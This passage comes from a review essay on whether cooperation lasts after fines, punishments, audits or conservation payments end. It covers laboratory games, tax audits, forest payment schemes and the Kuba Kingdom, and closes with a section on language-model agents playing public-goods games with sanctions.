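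The timing of the withdrawal may matter more than the kind of sanction. In the 40-round experiment by Sparks and colleagues, disapproval worked about as well as costly punishment for seven rounds and then lost its effect. Nelissen and Mulder stopped disapproval after six rounds, when it was probably still close to its most effective, and followed the groups for only three more. They argue that disapproval can keep a group cooperating through short lapses in enforcement, and don't claim that the effect would last much longer.

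### A recommendation compared with approval and punishment

If the effect of disapproval can outlast that of a fine, the effect of a message that sanctions nobody might last even longer. In *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger compared three incentives among 120 people in Strasbourg, assigning ten fixed groups of four to each. Every group played the standard game for five rounds without an incentive, ten with one and fifteen after it was removed.

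Players in some groups could punish one another, and those in others could send approval points, on the same terms as in Lefebvre and Stenger's experiment. Players in the remaining groups saw a red message in a blinking frame before every decision and had to click a button to acknowledge it. The message said that the best contribution for the player and the group was for each person to give all 20 tokens. Average contributions per player, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

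| | Rounds 1–5 (before) | Rounds 6–15 (incentive) | Rounds 16–30 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 5.0 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Approval points | 5.4 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| Monetary punishment | 5.4 | 14.8 | 7.6 |

Contributions fell most sharply when punishment ended, by about 7 tokens on average. Nakagawa and colleagues conclude that the recommendation had the most persistent effect, but on average, groups that had seen it went back almost exactly to where they had started, and groups that had punished gave the most afterwards.

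The conclusion comes from a regression that assumes contributions would have fallen steadily, by about 0.7 tokens a round, over all 30 rounds. Under that assumption, contributions that only return to their opening level in rounds 16 to 30 count as a large lasting benefit. The experiment had no control group that was never sanctioned, so it could not test the assumption. In Lefebvre and Stenger's experiment, groups without any incentive gave an average of 3.0 tokens in rounds 16 to 30, so all three incentives may have had a lasting effect. But those groups played without a pause, so the difference could again be a restart effect.

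Nakagawa and colleagues also asked whether the incentives affected some kinds of people more than others. Before the game, participants filled in a table like the one Fischbacher and Gächter had used. Nakagawa and colleagues classified 45 participants as strong conditional cooperators, who roughly matched what others gave, and 36 as weak ones, whose giving followed that of others less closely. Another 26 were free riders, and 13 fitted none of these types.

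While punishment was available, contributions differed little by type, with free riders giving 14.6 tokens and strong conditional cooperators 14.1. Under the recommendation, free riders gave about half as much as strong conditional cooperators. The next table shows how much each type's average contribution changed between the first five rounds and the last fifteen.

| Change in tokens | Recommendation | Approval points | Monetary punishment |
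|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders | +3.4 | +3.1 | +2.8 |
| Weak conditional cooperators | −0.7 | +0.9 | +3.1 |
| Strong conditional cooperators | −0.9 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

Free riders gave about 3 tokens more after each incentive than before it. Nakagawa and colleagues emphasize the increase after the recommendation, but the three increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.34), and the recommendation groups included only seven free riders. A simpler explanation for the increases is that the final phase lasted 15 rounds and the opening phase only five. A selfish player with fixed partners has more reason to give early in a long phase, because giving may keep the conditional cooperators contributing.

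They also report that approval points backfired on weak conditional cooperators. This result also comes from a regression, comparing them with strong conditional cooperators. But on average, weak conditional cooperators gave slightly more after the points ended than they had at the start.

Groups behaved differently from one another after punishment ended, which the averages don't show. Many players gave nothing and many gave everything, and contributions varied more than twice as much between groups and rounds as they had at the beginning. Some groups probably kept cooperating while others stopped. If so, it may be more useful to ask what distinguishes these groups than which incentive has the most lasting effect on average.

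### Who punishes, and what they gain from it

Groups may differ in how the punisher behaves. In *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions*, Harrell had groups of four play nine rounds without punishment and nine with it. Depending on the group, either everyone could punish or only one randomly chosen leader could. Contributions were about equally high under both systems. Afterwards, everyone played a surprise one-shot game in which nobody could punish or see what others gave.

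Leaders influenced their groups more by contributing than by punishing. For each extra token a leader gave, the other members gave about 0.3 tokens more in the next round, after adjusting for their earlier contributions. The punishment members received made no detectable difference to how much they gave next. A leader's contributions also predicted what the others gave in the final game, when the leader could no longer see or punish them.

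Harrell didn't assign leaders to be generous or selfish, so some of this correlation may exist because cooperative groups make their leaders more generous. The experiment also had no never-sanctioned control group, so it can't show how much of either system's effect remained. But it suggests that groups under identical sanctions can develop different norms.

A punisher's motives may matter too. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, paid some punishers a bonus for each punishment. In their version of the dictator game, the dictator could keep $20 or split it equally with the recipient. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the dictator, whatever the dictator had chosen. In their first experiment, with 950 dictators, dictators shared less when a paid punisher was watching than when there was no punisher (p = 0.03). Unpaid punishers made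 no detectable difference.

In the second experiment, which had 668 participants, dictators played four rounds without a punisher, then four with a paid punisher and four with an unpaid one, in either order. Compared with the last round before punishment, sharing held steady under unpaid punishers and fell under paid ones. The fall began in the first round with a paid punisher, before that punisher had taken money from anyone.

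Paid punishers punished unfairly more often, taking money from 23 percent of dictators who shared, compared with 8 percent for unpaid punishers. But they also punished selfishness more often, 72 percent of the time compared with 51. If these rates applied to the $10 penalty, sharing cost a dictator an expected $5.10 with a paid punisher and $5.70 with an unpaid one. A dictator who cared only about money would keep everything in both cases, but would gain slightly less by doing so with a paid punisher. The drop in sharing must therefore come from something else, such as resentment, fear of unfair punishment or a weaker sense that sharing was the right thing to do.

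In two further experiments, Alam and Rai tested what could undo the damage. In one, the computer always punished dictators who kept the money and never those who shared. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but people who believed their punisher was paid still shared less than the rest throughout. In the other, participants learned that punishers could act only against dictators who kept everything. This increased sharing overall, especially when punishers were paid.

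The switch between punishers is the closest these experiments come to a removal phase, and it shows little sign of lasting harm. Alam and Rai pooled both orders in their main analysis and report that the order of the punishers didn't affect the main results, so people seem to have responded mostly to the punisher they currently faced. However, punishment never ended once it had begun. Nobody has tested whether cooperation falls further when profitable punishment ends than when unpaid punishment does.

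### Rules that a group votes on

Players may also accept a sanction more readily when they have had a say in the rule it enforces. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, tested this with 160 students at Indiana University. Groups of four collected on-screen tokens worth 2 cents each, and new tokens appeared faster where more remained. A group that collected too quickly ran out of tokens and had to wait for the four-minute round to end.

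After three rounds without any rule, half the groups voted on one. They could agree, for example, to wait 60 seconds before collecting, or to divide the screen into four private areas. DeCaro and colleagues imposed rules on the other groups, in the same mix that the voting groups had chosen. In half the voting groups and half the others, players could spend one token to take two from another player during rounds 4 to 6. The experimenters then removed this power for the last three rounds but left the rule in place.

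| Ten groups in each condition | Change in harvest when the rule began (rounds 4–6) | How long tokens lasted in rounds 7–9, out of 240 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Voted rule, punishment in rounds 4–6 | Largest increase | About 210 |
| Voted rule, never any punishment | Smaller increase | About 210 |
| Imposed rule, never any punishment | Smaller increase | About 210 |
| Imposed rule, punishment in rounds 4–6 | No significant increase | About 125 |

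Before there were any rules, tokens lasted about 165 seconds. Groups that had voted and could punish collected the most tokens in rounds 4 to 6, and they still collected the most after punishment ended. Groups with an imposed rule and punishment collected the fewest in both periods. The effect of punishment depended on whether the group had voted, both while punishment was available (p = 0.013) and afterwards (p = 0.024).

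The experiment compared both voted and imposed rules with their own never-sanctioned controls, and the two comparisons gave opposite results. After a vote, the benefit of punishment seems to have lasted for at least three rounds. Under an imposed rule, there was no benefit to preserve because punishment was already failing while players could use it. Compliance fell by a further 18 percent when punishment ended, but the overall pattern of harvests did not change significantly. The imposed-rule results are better evidence that imposed enforcement can crowd out cooperation than that removing it does new harm.

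Players rarely punished anyone. Over three rounds, they did so 30 times in the groups that had voted and 36 times in the groups with imposed rules, or about three times per group. The difference must therefore come mostly from how players interpreted the threat of punishment.

DeCaro and colleagues attribute the lasting effect of enforcement to the people who lost the vote. In 19 of the 20 voting groups, the winning rule had only two supporters, so half the members had wanted something else. Without punishment, those members broke the rule and took tokens while the winners held back. With punishment, they complied from the start, appear to have grown more willing to accept the rule, and kept complying after punishment was removed. On this account, the effect lasted because enforcement gave sceptics time to see that the rule worked. But the evidence for each step is weak, since the rise in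 acceptance among people who had doubted the rule and the pattern in compliance were only marginally significant (p = 0.075 and p = 0.10, respectively).

In surveys taken before punishment ended, groups that had voted and could punish rated their acceptance of the rule at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.2 to 3.5 in the other three conditions. A sense of security and the hope of higher earnings explained 33 percent of the variation in acceptance between individuals. DeCaro and colleagues then added agreement between the rule and a person's own values to the analysis, which explained another 7 percent. Players may have kept to the rule mainly because they had learned that it paid, which is more a changed belief than an internalized norm. The rule also stayed in force after punishment ended, and everyone could still see who was breaking it.

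There were only ten groups in each condition, and the groups assigned to have punishment had collected fewer tokens before it was available (p = 0.026). DeCaro and colleagues report that adjusting for this did not change the results. They also suspect that a vote may not help every community. They cite an experiment by Vollan in which Namibian groups with high trust cooperated less when players could be punished, while South African groups with low trust cooperated more, especially after a unanimous vote. This fits the idea that sanctions do the most harm where people already trust each other.

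### Separating the vote from the voters

Many experiments on consent let groups decide whether to have a sanction. Groups that choose one may contain more cooperative people, who would have behaved better under any system. DeCaro and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning which groups voted and which had punishment. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, solved it for experiments in which groups vote on the sanction itself.

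In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a new partner from the group each round. The groups then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut the defector's earnings from 60 points to 48, slightly less than the 50 points from mutual cooperation. In some groups, the computer chose at random whether to introduce the fine, regardless of the votes, and players were told this. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine but differed in whether the vote had counted.

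Among people who had voted for the fine, 82 percent cooperated in the next round if the vote had decided whether to impose it, compared with 58 percent if the computer had (p = 0.009). Among those who had voted against it, about 41 percent cooperated in both cases. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to the fine itself, 14 to people having chosen it, and only 4 to differences between the people in the two kinds of group.

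A vote also shows participants how many others want cooperation, which could lead them to expect more of it. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran extra sessions in which the computer imposed the fine but some participants learned that at least two members of their group had voted for it. In these groups, 62.5 percent of the fine's supporters cooperated, still significantly below the 82 percent who did so when the fine was imposed by vote. Knowing how others had voted therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

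Dal Bó and colleagues never removed the fine, which stayed in force through the final round. There are reasons to doubt that the whole effect would survive removal. Even with the fine, a player who cared only about money should cooperate only if at least 94 percent sure that the partner would too:

$$50q + 10(1-q) > 48q + 40(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \tfrac{30}{32} \approx 0.94$$

where *q* is the chance that the partner cooperates. A vote may help people reach this level of confidence by making cooperation the obvious choice for everyone. Without the fine, defecting earns more however confident a player is, so for selfish players the vote would stop mattering. It could still affect conditional cooperators, or people who feel bound by a decision they took part in. Ending the fine after ten rounds, both in groups whose votes had counted and in groups whose votes had not, would show how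 much of the 14 points depends on it.

### Telling people why the sanction ended

An authority that lifts a sanction without a vote can still give a reason for doing so. Posten and colleagues ran five online experiments with 2,823 Americans to test whether the reason matters. Participants played in groups of four, which the computer reshuffled every round, and divided 10 tokens between themselves and the group. Each token they kept earned them 3 tokens, and each token they contributed earned every member 2. Contributing a token therefore left its owner 1 token worse off and gave the other three players 6 in total, a much better return for the group than in the standard game.

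The first round had a sanction and the second did not. Before the second round, some participants read that the researchers had removed the sanction because "We trust that most people invest sufficiently." Others read that the researchers did not trust most people to invest sufficiently, and a third group got no reason. The experiments covered three kinds of sanction.

| Study | Participants | Sanction in round 1 | Trust message compared with no reason, round 2 |
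|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | Automatic fine for one randomly drawn member | Higher (p = 0.010) |
| 2a | 606 | Punishment by a player from another group | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| 2b | 400 | As in 2a, but the punisher also lifted the sanction | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 610 | Punishment by one randomly drawn member | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| 4 | 603 | As in Study 3 | Not compared (the third group kept the sanction) |

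Across the four main studies (all but 2b), contributions were on average 25 percent higher with the trust message than when no reason was given. The effect was smallest in Study 1, where the sanction had been too weak to deter a selfish player. The fine was 1.6 tokens for each token withheld, but only one member in four faced it, so the expected fine was 0.4 tokens per token withheld, less than half of what a player gained by withholding it.

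Participants who got no reason gave about as much as those who read that the researchers distrusted them. People don't seem to take the end of a sanction as a sign that others can be trusted unless somebody suggests it. Posten and colleagues conclude that people expect others to stop cooperating once a sanction ends. Participants may also have ignored the distrust message because it made little sense, as few authorities would abolish a penalty on the grounds that people can't be trusted.

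Study 4 compared the trust message with keeping the sanction. In round 2, participants who had lost the sanction but read the trust message contributed about as much as participants who still faced it (p = 0.558). In round 3, nobody faced a sanction and everyone read the same instructions. Participants who had read the trust message in round 2 still gave more than those who had read the distrust message, and also more than those whose sanction had just ended without explanation (p = 0.004 for both comparisons).

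Posten and colleagues call the trust message a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people who hear that others are trustworthy come to believe it and behave accordingly. Participants who read the message rated their fellow players as more trustworthy, but they did so after deciding how much to contribute, so people who had been generous may have assumed that others were too. In Study 1, trust helped to explain the difference between the trust and distrust messages, but not between the trust message and no reason.

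Every group had faced a sanction, so the share of the sanction's effect that was retained cannot be calculated. The trust message may have preserved part of that effect. Or it may be a general appeal, much like the supervisor's email in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, that would have raised contributions by 25 percent even among people who had never faced a sanction. Giving the same message to never-sanctioned groups would show which is true.

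Participants may also have been trying to please the researchers. A researcher who expresses trust that people will "invest sufficiently" makes it fairly clear what they ought to do. Study 2b best answers this objection, because the message came from another participant and still worked. But that participant held a position of authority, and the message still implied a right amount to give. Posten and colleagues acknowledge that the message may have drawn attention to a norm of cooperation, and they suggest comparing it with an explicit statement of the norm.

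The sanction lasted a single round, so participants had no time to form a habit or become dependent on enforcement. They also received no feedback until the end of the study, so nobody had felt a punishment or seen a partner cooperate under threat of one. After the sanction ended, they could not find out whether the others deserved the researchers' trust. The message raised contributions in round 3, but participants had no experience by then that could have contradicted it.

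In a longer game with feedback, players would soon compare the message with what their partners gave. If the message works only by raising expectations, its effect should fade as quickly as any other optimism about what partners will give, by about a quarter each round on Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates. The effect could last longer if the message also changed what people thought they ought to give.

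## What happens outside the laboratory when fines, audits and payments end

The removal phase of a laboratory experiment is usually over within an hour. Outside the laboratory, researchers can follow people for years, but governments rarely end enforcement in a way that leaves a comparison group. Nolan describes Serengeti National Park, where heavy enforcement kept poaching low until enforcement funding fell and poaching rose again. Deterrence would explain this, but so would a simultaneous rise in the price of bushmeat. Without a similar park whose funding held steady, we can't tell the two apart. The day-care study did have a comparison group, but it followed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended.

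Tax audits and conservation payments allow longer tests, because governments and researchers have sometimes assigned them at random.

### Tax returns in the years after an audit

In an audit, a tax authority checks whether a tax return is correct. Authorities mostly pick returns that look suspicious, so the people they audit already differ from everyone else. But the British and American authorities also audit some people at random, and researchers can compare these people's later returns with those of similar people who were not selected.

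Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) found in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* that people reported more tax for five years after an audit. They used a British programme of random audits covering more than 53,000 tax returns. According to the 2019 working paper by Advani and colleagues, 36 percent of audited returns understated the tax owed. The average audit recovered £826 straight away and another £1,230 over the next five years because people changed what they reported. The effect peaked two years after the audited tax year and had nearly disappeared by the eighth.

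American taxpayers responded in much the same way. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) studied random audits from 2006 to 2009 and found that tax payments rose substantially in the following years. The rise was short-lived for income that no employer or bank reports to the tax authority. In their earlier draft (2015), audited people were reporting about $1,200 a year more taxable income than the comparison group by the second year, and still were in the sixth.

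In the draft, people who ran their own businesses followed a different pattern. Their reported business income rose by more than $1,000 in each of the first two years, but the difference from the comparison group then faded, and by years five and six they were reporting less than that group. DeBacker and colleagues suggest that these taxpayers may have become more aggressive in their reporting than before the audit. But the audits also made people much more likely to stop reporting any business income. Some may have closed the business or become employees, which would lower the average without anyone hiding more income.

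### Why the effect can last without a norm

In Britain, the extra self-employment and dividend income that people reported after an audit was close to zero three years after its peak, while the effect on reported pension income was still about 80 percent of its peak after six years. This suggests that audits don't simply make people more honest, since an honest person should go on reporting every kind of income correctly.

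Advani and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tax office learns from an audit. Suppose an audit shows that a retired teacher left a £3,000 pension off a tax return. Pensions hardly change from year to year, so the office can tell if the teacher leaves it off again. A shopkeeper whose audited profit was £30,000 can report £20,000 two years later without raising much suspicion, because profits sometimes fall.

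How quickly the information goes out of date depends on how closely one year's income resembles the next. If the correlation between successive years is $\rho$, and older years add nothing further, then the correlation between the audited year and the year *h* years later is

$$\rho^h$$

If, to use invented figures, the correlation between one year's income and the next were 0.98 for a pension and 0.7 for business profits, the correlation over five years would be 0.90 and 0.17. After five years, the audit would still restrain a teacher with a pension, even one with no conscience, but would barely restrain a shopkeeper.

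Taxpayers' beliefs about the risk of another audit could also keep reported income high for years. Suppose someone starts with the expectations of a person who has seen one audit in 20 years, and so estimates the risk at 5 percent a year. An audit the following year makes it two in 21, or 9.5 percent. It would then take 19 years without an audit for the estimate to fall back to 5 percent. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out that the basic economic model of tax compliance offers little guidance on such after-effects. The model takes the audit rate and penalties as given, so an audit cannot change anyone's view of them.

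These explanations make different predictions. If an audit convinces people that penalties are harsher than they thought, its effect should be permanent. If it raises the perceived risk of another audit, the effect should fade at the same rate for every source of income. If it gives the tax office information about people's income, the effect should fade faster for volatile income, because that information goes out of date sooner. Advani and colleagues found this last pattern.

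To check that this wasn't just a difference between pensioners and business owners, the researchers looked at people with more than one source of income. They compared five sources two at a time, and in eight of the ten pairs the more volatile source declined faster. They calculate a 5.5 percent probability of getting at least eight such results by chance, but this treats the ten comparisons as independent, although they all come from the same five sources. If the five sources were ranked at random, at least eight pairs would fit the pattern about 12 percent of the time. The evidence is suggestive, and the American finding that people with volatile incomes soon returned to their old behaviour supports it.

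A second result fits the information explanation. People whose returns were correct did not change what they reported, whereas those with errors did, whether or not they had to pay a penalty. Four years after the audited year, the audit still made people with errors 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to report more tax than they had before it. But taxpayers learn from audits too, which could explain the same result. Someone who had misunderstood which expenses count would correct the mistake, with or without a penalty, and would have no reason to repeat it.

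Neither kind of learning is cooperation in the sense of the public-goods game. Taxes pay for things that everyone shares, but people can't see what their neighbours report, so conditional cooperation can hardly explain a change in one audited person's returns. Enforcement also continued. About 2.8 percent of the British taxpayers who filed returns faced a targeted audit each year, and people who had already been audited could be audited again. The studies are therefore closer to an experiment in which people have been punished once and could be punished again than to one in which punishment has been removed.

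### Audits that make compliance worse

Some audits seem to have the opposite effect. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that American corporations gradually avoided tax more aggressively for a few years after an audit, then sharply reduced their avoidance. This makes sense if managers think another audit is unlikely at first but becomes more likely over time. In some laboratory experiments, students also evaded more tax immediately after an audit. Crowding-out would not predict the later improvement, because a company that had lost its willingness to pay would have no reason to regain it a few years later.

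For individuals, an audit's effect may depend on what the auditor finds. In *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019) studied ordinary, non-random audits of about 7,500 self-employed Americans. They estimate that people who received an additional tax bill reported 64 percent more taxable income in the first year after the audit. They also find that audits can reduce compliance substantially. According to Kasper and Alm, compliance rose among people whom the auditors found non-compliant and fell among the others.

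A taxpayer whose hidden income goes undetected in an audit learns that audits are less dangerous than they seemed. An honest taxpayer might resent being suspected, which would be closer to crowding-out. Advani and colleagues found neither response among people with correct returns in the British random audits. Lederman (2018) reviewed the wider evidence in *Does Enforcement Reduce Voluntary Tax Compliance?* and concluded that field studies suggest audits are an effective deterrent, despite the fear that they undermine people's willingness to pay.

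### Paying people to conserve a shared forest

Conservation payments are closer to the public-goods game, because each household in a village that shares a forest gains from cutting trees, while everyone bears the loss. Governments and charities sometimes pay people to leave the trees standing, usually for a fixed period. Critics worry that once the payments end, people will cut more than they did before the payments began.

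In an experiment in Bolivia, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda, 1,200 people from 54 villages near tropical forests played a game in groups of eight. In each of 24 rounds, each person could take up to ten trees from a shared forest. In rounds 9 to 16, some groups could earn a bonus for every member. They were certain to get it if nobody took any trees, and the chance fell to zero as the harvest approached half the forest. Members of other groups could talk to one another before each of these rounds, and a third set of groups had both the bonus and the chance to talk. The table shows the average number of trees each person took per round.

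| | Before (rounds 1–8) | During (rounds 9–16) | After (rounds 17–24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 3.60 | 2.93 | 3.45 |
| Conversation | 3.45 | 2.58 | 2.78 |
| Bonus and conversation | 3.45 | 1.79 | 2.65 |

People did not take more trees after the bonus ended than before it began. Where they had received only the bonus, the lasting reduction was just 4 percent, which was statistically significant when comparing individual choices but not when comparing whole groups (p = 0.13). Groups that had talked were still taking about 20 percent fewer trees.

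The effect of conversation may have lasted better because people were left with an agreement about how much to take, which nobody cancelled when the experimenters stopped the talking. The agreement could have worked as a norm or as a reason to expect restraint from the others, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

In both kinds of group that received the bonus, people who said before the game that they trusted others conserved more after the bonus ended, the opposite of what the loss-of-trust view might suggest. In groups that had also talked, the most trusting people took an estimated 35 percent fewer trees than at the start. They may have seen their partners' restraint as confirmation that others can be trusted, even though the bonus was an obvious alternative explanation. The researchers measured trust but didn't vary it, so something else about trusting people could be responsible.

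### What a control group changes

The five-country experiment had no control groups that played all 24 rounds without a bonus or conversation. Hoenow, Bensch and Kirk (2026), in *Introducing and Terminating Monetary Incentives in Non-Regenerating Forests*, included such a control in a similar game with 518 farmers in northern Namibia, where forest grows back so slowly that clearing it is almost permanent.

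Groups of seven farmers shared a forest of 28 parcels. In each of four rounds, a farmer could stay on an old field and earn 1 Namibian dollar, or clear a parcel and earn 3.50. At the end, everyone received 1 dollar for each parcel still standing. Clearing a parcel therefore left a farmer 1.50 dollars better off and cost the other six a total of 6 dollars. The groups played this game three times, starting with a full forest each time.

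In the second game, some farmers received 1 dollar for each round in which they didn't clear, and others paid a fee of 1 dollar for each parcel they cleared. Both changes reduced the gain from clearing to 0.50 dollars. In a third set of groups, every member received 0.50 dollars a round as long as at least half the forest remained. All three incentives ended before the third game. The averages below combine the published starting levels with the published changes.

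| Parcels cleared per farmer, out of 4 | First game | Second game (incentive) | Third game (no incentive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 1.94 | 1.63 | 1.77 |
| Group reward | 2.10 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Individual fee | 1.91 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Control, never any incentive | 1.84 | 1.65 | 1.55 |

The fee had almost no lasting effect compared with the control groups, which had no incentive. After it ended, farmers who had paid it cleared 0.31 fewer parcels than in their first game, a statistically significant improvement, but the control groups also improved by 0.29 parcels. Farmers who had received a reward improved by 0.12 parcels less than the control groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

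Hoenow and colleagues did not expect the control groups to improve and think the improvement was related to the design of their game. Compared with the control groups, the incentives had no clear effect even while they were in force, so calculating what share of the effect lasted would be meaningless. The farmers also couldn't talk to one another, and communication had the most durable effect in the five-country experiment.

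Restraint in the Namibian control groups grew by 16 percent between the first and third games, almost as much as the lasting reduction in groups that had talked in the five-country experiment. The five-country result is still hard to attribute to a general trend, because groups that had only the bonus played the same 24 rounds and improved by just 4 percent. The lasting effect of the bonus itself is much less certain.

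Other experiments of this kind have also mostly found that ending payments does no harm. Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022), in *Ending Ecoservices Payments Does Not Crowd Out Lab-in-the-field Forest Conservation*, found that Colombian participants at worst returned to their earlier level of conservation, and a comparison with unpaid groups supported this. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments with 2,894 people and found no crowding-out on average after payments ended. They also doubt how well the existing experiments predict behaviour elsewhere. Participants made only about 15 decisions each, so even a synthesis of this size provides little evidence about what happens a year later.

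### Six years after payments stopped in Uganda

A conservation programme in western Uganda paid villages that researchers had chosen at random. Six years after the last payment, Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, offered people a choice of tree seedlings, some better for the environment than others. People in the formerly paid villages were as likely to choose the environmentally friendly seedlings as people in villages that had never received payments. The two groups also reported similar tree planting, and the attitudes and motives behind their choices did not differ systematically.

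This is good evidence against lasting crowding-out, but it also doesn't support a lasting habit of conservation. If the payments had made people care more about the environment, they should have chosen the better seedlings more often. The effect might also have lasted a year or two and then faded.

Other people may benefit from a tree, but choosing a seedling for one's own land doesn't require trusting the neighbours to show restraint, so the result can't rule out a change in how villagers managed a resource together. Vorlaufer, de Laat and Engel come closer to this question in *Do Payments for Environmental Services Affect Forest Access and Social Preferences*, which examines whether landowners in the same country still shared access to natural resources after a payment programme had ended. They conclude that the programme avoided the lasting harm critics had feared, which was that paid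 landowners would shut poorer neighbours out. Landowners in formerly paid villages also had more egalitarian preferences than those in the control villages.

That last result suggests a small benefit for cooperation, but the payments had not enforced equality. Landowners may have become more willing to share because they were better off, or because the programme made them think about neighbours who had received nothing.

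### The descendants of the Kuba Kingdom

Enforcement that lasts for generations might change what parents teach their children. Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, looked for such an effect in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the early 17th century, an outsider, Shyaam, united a group of villages there into the Kuba Kingdom, which developed courts with juries, a police force and taxes. Rivers formed most of the kingdom's borders, and the Lele lived across one of them. They had migrated to the region with several of the Kuba groups and shared their ancestry, but had no central state.

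The researchers tested 499 people, including 80 Kuba, in the city of Kananga in 2013 and 2014. Kananga is about 300 kilometres by road from the old Kuba capital, so the participants lived outside the institutions that had governed their ancestors. Alone in a tent, each participant divided 30 100-franc notes between themselves and either another person or the provincial government. Before each roll of a die with three black and three white sides, the participant silently assigned one colour to each party. They were supposed to give the note to the party whose colour came up.

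Nobody could detect an individual cheat, but honest players would have given away 1,500 of the 3,000 francs on average. Participants gave away about 1,000, and the Kuba gave 112 francs less than the others, or about one of the 30 banknotes. The gap between the Lele and the Kuba groups that shared their ancestry was slightly larger, at 141 francs. In another game, in which participants handled cash in private, 10 percent of the Kuba, or only eight of the 80 in the sample, stole some of it at least once, compared with 3.8 percent of the others.

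These results suggest the opposite of what some historians and sociologists have argued, that strong states teach people to obey rules for their own sake. Lowes and colleagues explain the results with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, in which parents care how their children behave and can make an effort to teach them to dislike cheating. Suppose that, where the state is weak, a child without this teaching would cheat 60 percent of the time, and a child with it 5 percent. Teaching then reduces cheating by 55 percentage points. If courts and police lower the first figure to 10 percent, teaching reduces cheating by only 5 points, and fewer parents will think it worth the effort. Their children then grow up with weaker norms, which show only where nobody is enforcing the rules.

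This can happen without any adult losing a motive, whereas in the usual account of crowding-out adults do lose one. Even the six-year follow-up in Uganda would have been too short to reveal it.

Parents' answers give the explanation some support. When asked which qualities children should learn at home, Kuba participants chose fewer of the four related to following rules, such as obedience and responsibility, than Lele participants did, a gap of 16 percentage points. For four qualities unrelated to rules, such as imagination, the gap was 7 points and could have been due to chance. But both estimates are imprecise, so the Kuba may put less weight on teaching values in general. The Bindi, another large group in the sample, were even less likely than the Kuba to choose the qualities related to rules.

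Lowes and colleagues found no sign that differences in income, colonial treatment, trust in the researchers or understanding of the games explained the cheating. But they can't rule out everything else that might have happened on only one side of the river in almost four centuries. Adding participants makes the estimated difference between the Kuba and their neighbours more precise, but the evidence still comes from a single kingdom, whose courts, taxes and police were introduced together.

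The Kuba differed from the other participants in how honestly they followed a rule, which is only part of cooperation. When the same people could openly decide how much money to give away, the Kuba were about as generous as everyone else.

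## Whether the human findings apply to AI agents

Researchers now run public-goods games with language-model agents, which read the rules and the results so far and then decide how much to contribute. Many of these games include punishments or rewards, but no published experiment appears to have withdrawn a sanction partway through and kept the agents playing. None of the simulations that Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *PAVE* tested what happens to compliance when enforcement stops midway.

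Nobody can therefore calculate a retained share for AI agents yet, but existing experiments do show whether agents respond to sanctions and whether other influences on them last.

### Language models in games with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. At the start of every round, each agent chose between two institutions. In one, members could spend a token to take 3 tokens from another member or to give another member 1. The other had no sanctions. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

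| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning institution | Punishment relative to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium setting) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

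The experiment can't show how much of the cooperation the sanctions caused, because agents inclined to cooperate may also have preferred the sanctioning institution. The same problem arises when human groups vote for a fine. An agent's move to the sanction-free institution also doesn't count as a removal of sanctions, because the agent chose to leave. The models also used sanctions differently from people, who punished more than they rewarded. Removing the sanctioning institution from GPT-4o would mostly remove rewards.

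In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) decided for the agents whether there would be enforcement. In some groups of five, a manager could punish or reward the others. Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 percent of decisions without a manager and in 100 percent with one. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to the manager's power to punish, but in this comparison only the groups with a manager could talk. When Grok agents could talk but had no manager, they contributed in 95 percent of decisions, so the manager may explain very little of the increase.

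A fairer comparison comes from groups that mixed five different models and could always talk. With an elected manager, agents contributed something 99 to 100 percent of the time. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mix that included Qwen Plus, and almost the same in the one that didn't. Enforcement seems to have mattered mainly where a group contained a committed free rider. The groups without a manager had never had one, so they resemble the never-sanctioned controls in a human experiment, and the comparison doesn't test what happens when sanctions are removed.

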